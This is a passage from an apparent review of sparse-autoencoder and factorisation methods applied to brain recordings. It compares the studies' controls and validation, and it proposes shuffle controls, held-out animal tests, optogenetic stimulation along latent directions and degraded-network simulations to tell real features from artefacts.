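| Zimnik and colleagues | Neural populations and one artificial network | PCA, ICA, NMF and others | Task stages, roles of worm neurons | Random rotations of PCA | Several monkeys and eight worms | None |
| Wasserman and colleagues | Real and predicted voxel responses | Voxels, PCA, ICA, NMF | General function of each region | None for the latents | Eight people, with several runs pooled | None |
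| *Beyond Black Boxes* | A model of mouse recordings | The model's original values | Gratings shown to the mice | None | 12 SAEs on one model | In the model only |
| Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues | Three EEG models | Models without SAEs | Clinical labels | Latents replaced in random order | Three models | In the models only |
| Guo and colleagues | Two language models | Original activity, PCA, word ratings | Earlier maps of the cortex | Random latents | Eight people | None |
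| Aoki and colleagues | A brain and a language model together | Earlier encoding models | None | Brain responses shuffled in time | One person | None |

The studies that could best check their results against known answers used small dictionaries, while those with large dictionaries had to rely more on labels and the images that most strongly activated each latent. DUNL and SCA therefore provide more convincing validation, but their methods differ considerably from the SAEs used on language models. BrainExplore uses SAEs more like those, but it has no random control for its latents and no causal test.

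Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale that runs from showing that it is present in a network's activity to explaining what the network computes. Claims near the top require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour. The models of mouse and EEG data allow such interventions, but these change only the model's output. No study in the table intervened on a latent's pattern in a living brain.

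### Experiments that could distinguish real features from artefacts

Shuffling a recording is the cheapest improvement, since it needs no new data. Different shuffles remove different kinds of structure:

| What to shuffle | What this removes | What it would mean if the latents looked just as good |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's responses, separately, across all images | Coordination between neurons | The SAE can build such latents from unrelated neurons |
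| The images paired with whole response patterns | The link between images and activity | The labelling method finds themes in arbitrary sets of images |
| Each neuron's responses across repeats of the same image | Fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial | The latents depend on the images more than on arousal or movement |

The first two results would count against any study, but the third would support a study of vision. None of the shuffles can show whether the latents come from the photographs alone. Testing that would require the random-network control suggested earlier for the macaque recordings.

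Held-out animals would provide a harder test. No two animals share neurons, so researchers cannot apply a latent's pattern directly to another animal. They could instead fit a mapping between two animals' recordings using half of the stimuli, then test on the other half whether the latent responds as predicted. They should run the same test with single neurons, principal components and random directions. The number of animals matters more than the number of trials. If researchers use a latent to make a yes-or-no prediction about each of five new animals, all five predictions will be right by chance about 3% of the time.

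The most informative experiment would stimulate neurons along a latent's direction. Suppose a mouse has learned to report which way a grating moves, and an SAE trained on its visual cortex has a latent for rightward motion. Researchers could use light to activate the neurons with large positive weights in the latent's pattern. If the label is right, the mouse should report rightward motion more often, with little change in its other choices. As a control, they could activate an equal number of neurons that also prefer rightward motion but don't belong to the pattern. If this worked just as well, the latent would have added nothing to what the tuning of single neurons already showed.

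In such an experiment, activating neurons would reproduce only the positive part of a pattern, so the researchers would have to silence the neurons with negative weights at the same time. Strong stimulation could push the population into a state that never occurs naturally. Weak stimulation, within the range of activity seen in the recording, would reduce this risk, but its effect on behaviour might be too small to detect. Bal's results are a reason to test silencing separately, since a pattern that can control a feature may be useless for detecting it.

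Researchers could also make an AI model as hard to study as a brain. They could take a small network whose features they already understand, record only 110 of its units on 1,100 inputs, and add noise like that of real spikes. An SAE that had worked on the full network might find few of those features. Researchers could repeat this on many such samples and use the failure rate in place of the invented 70% in the earlier calculation. They would then know how much a failure in a real recording should count against the method.
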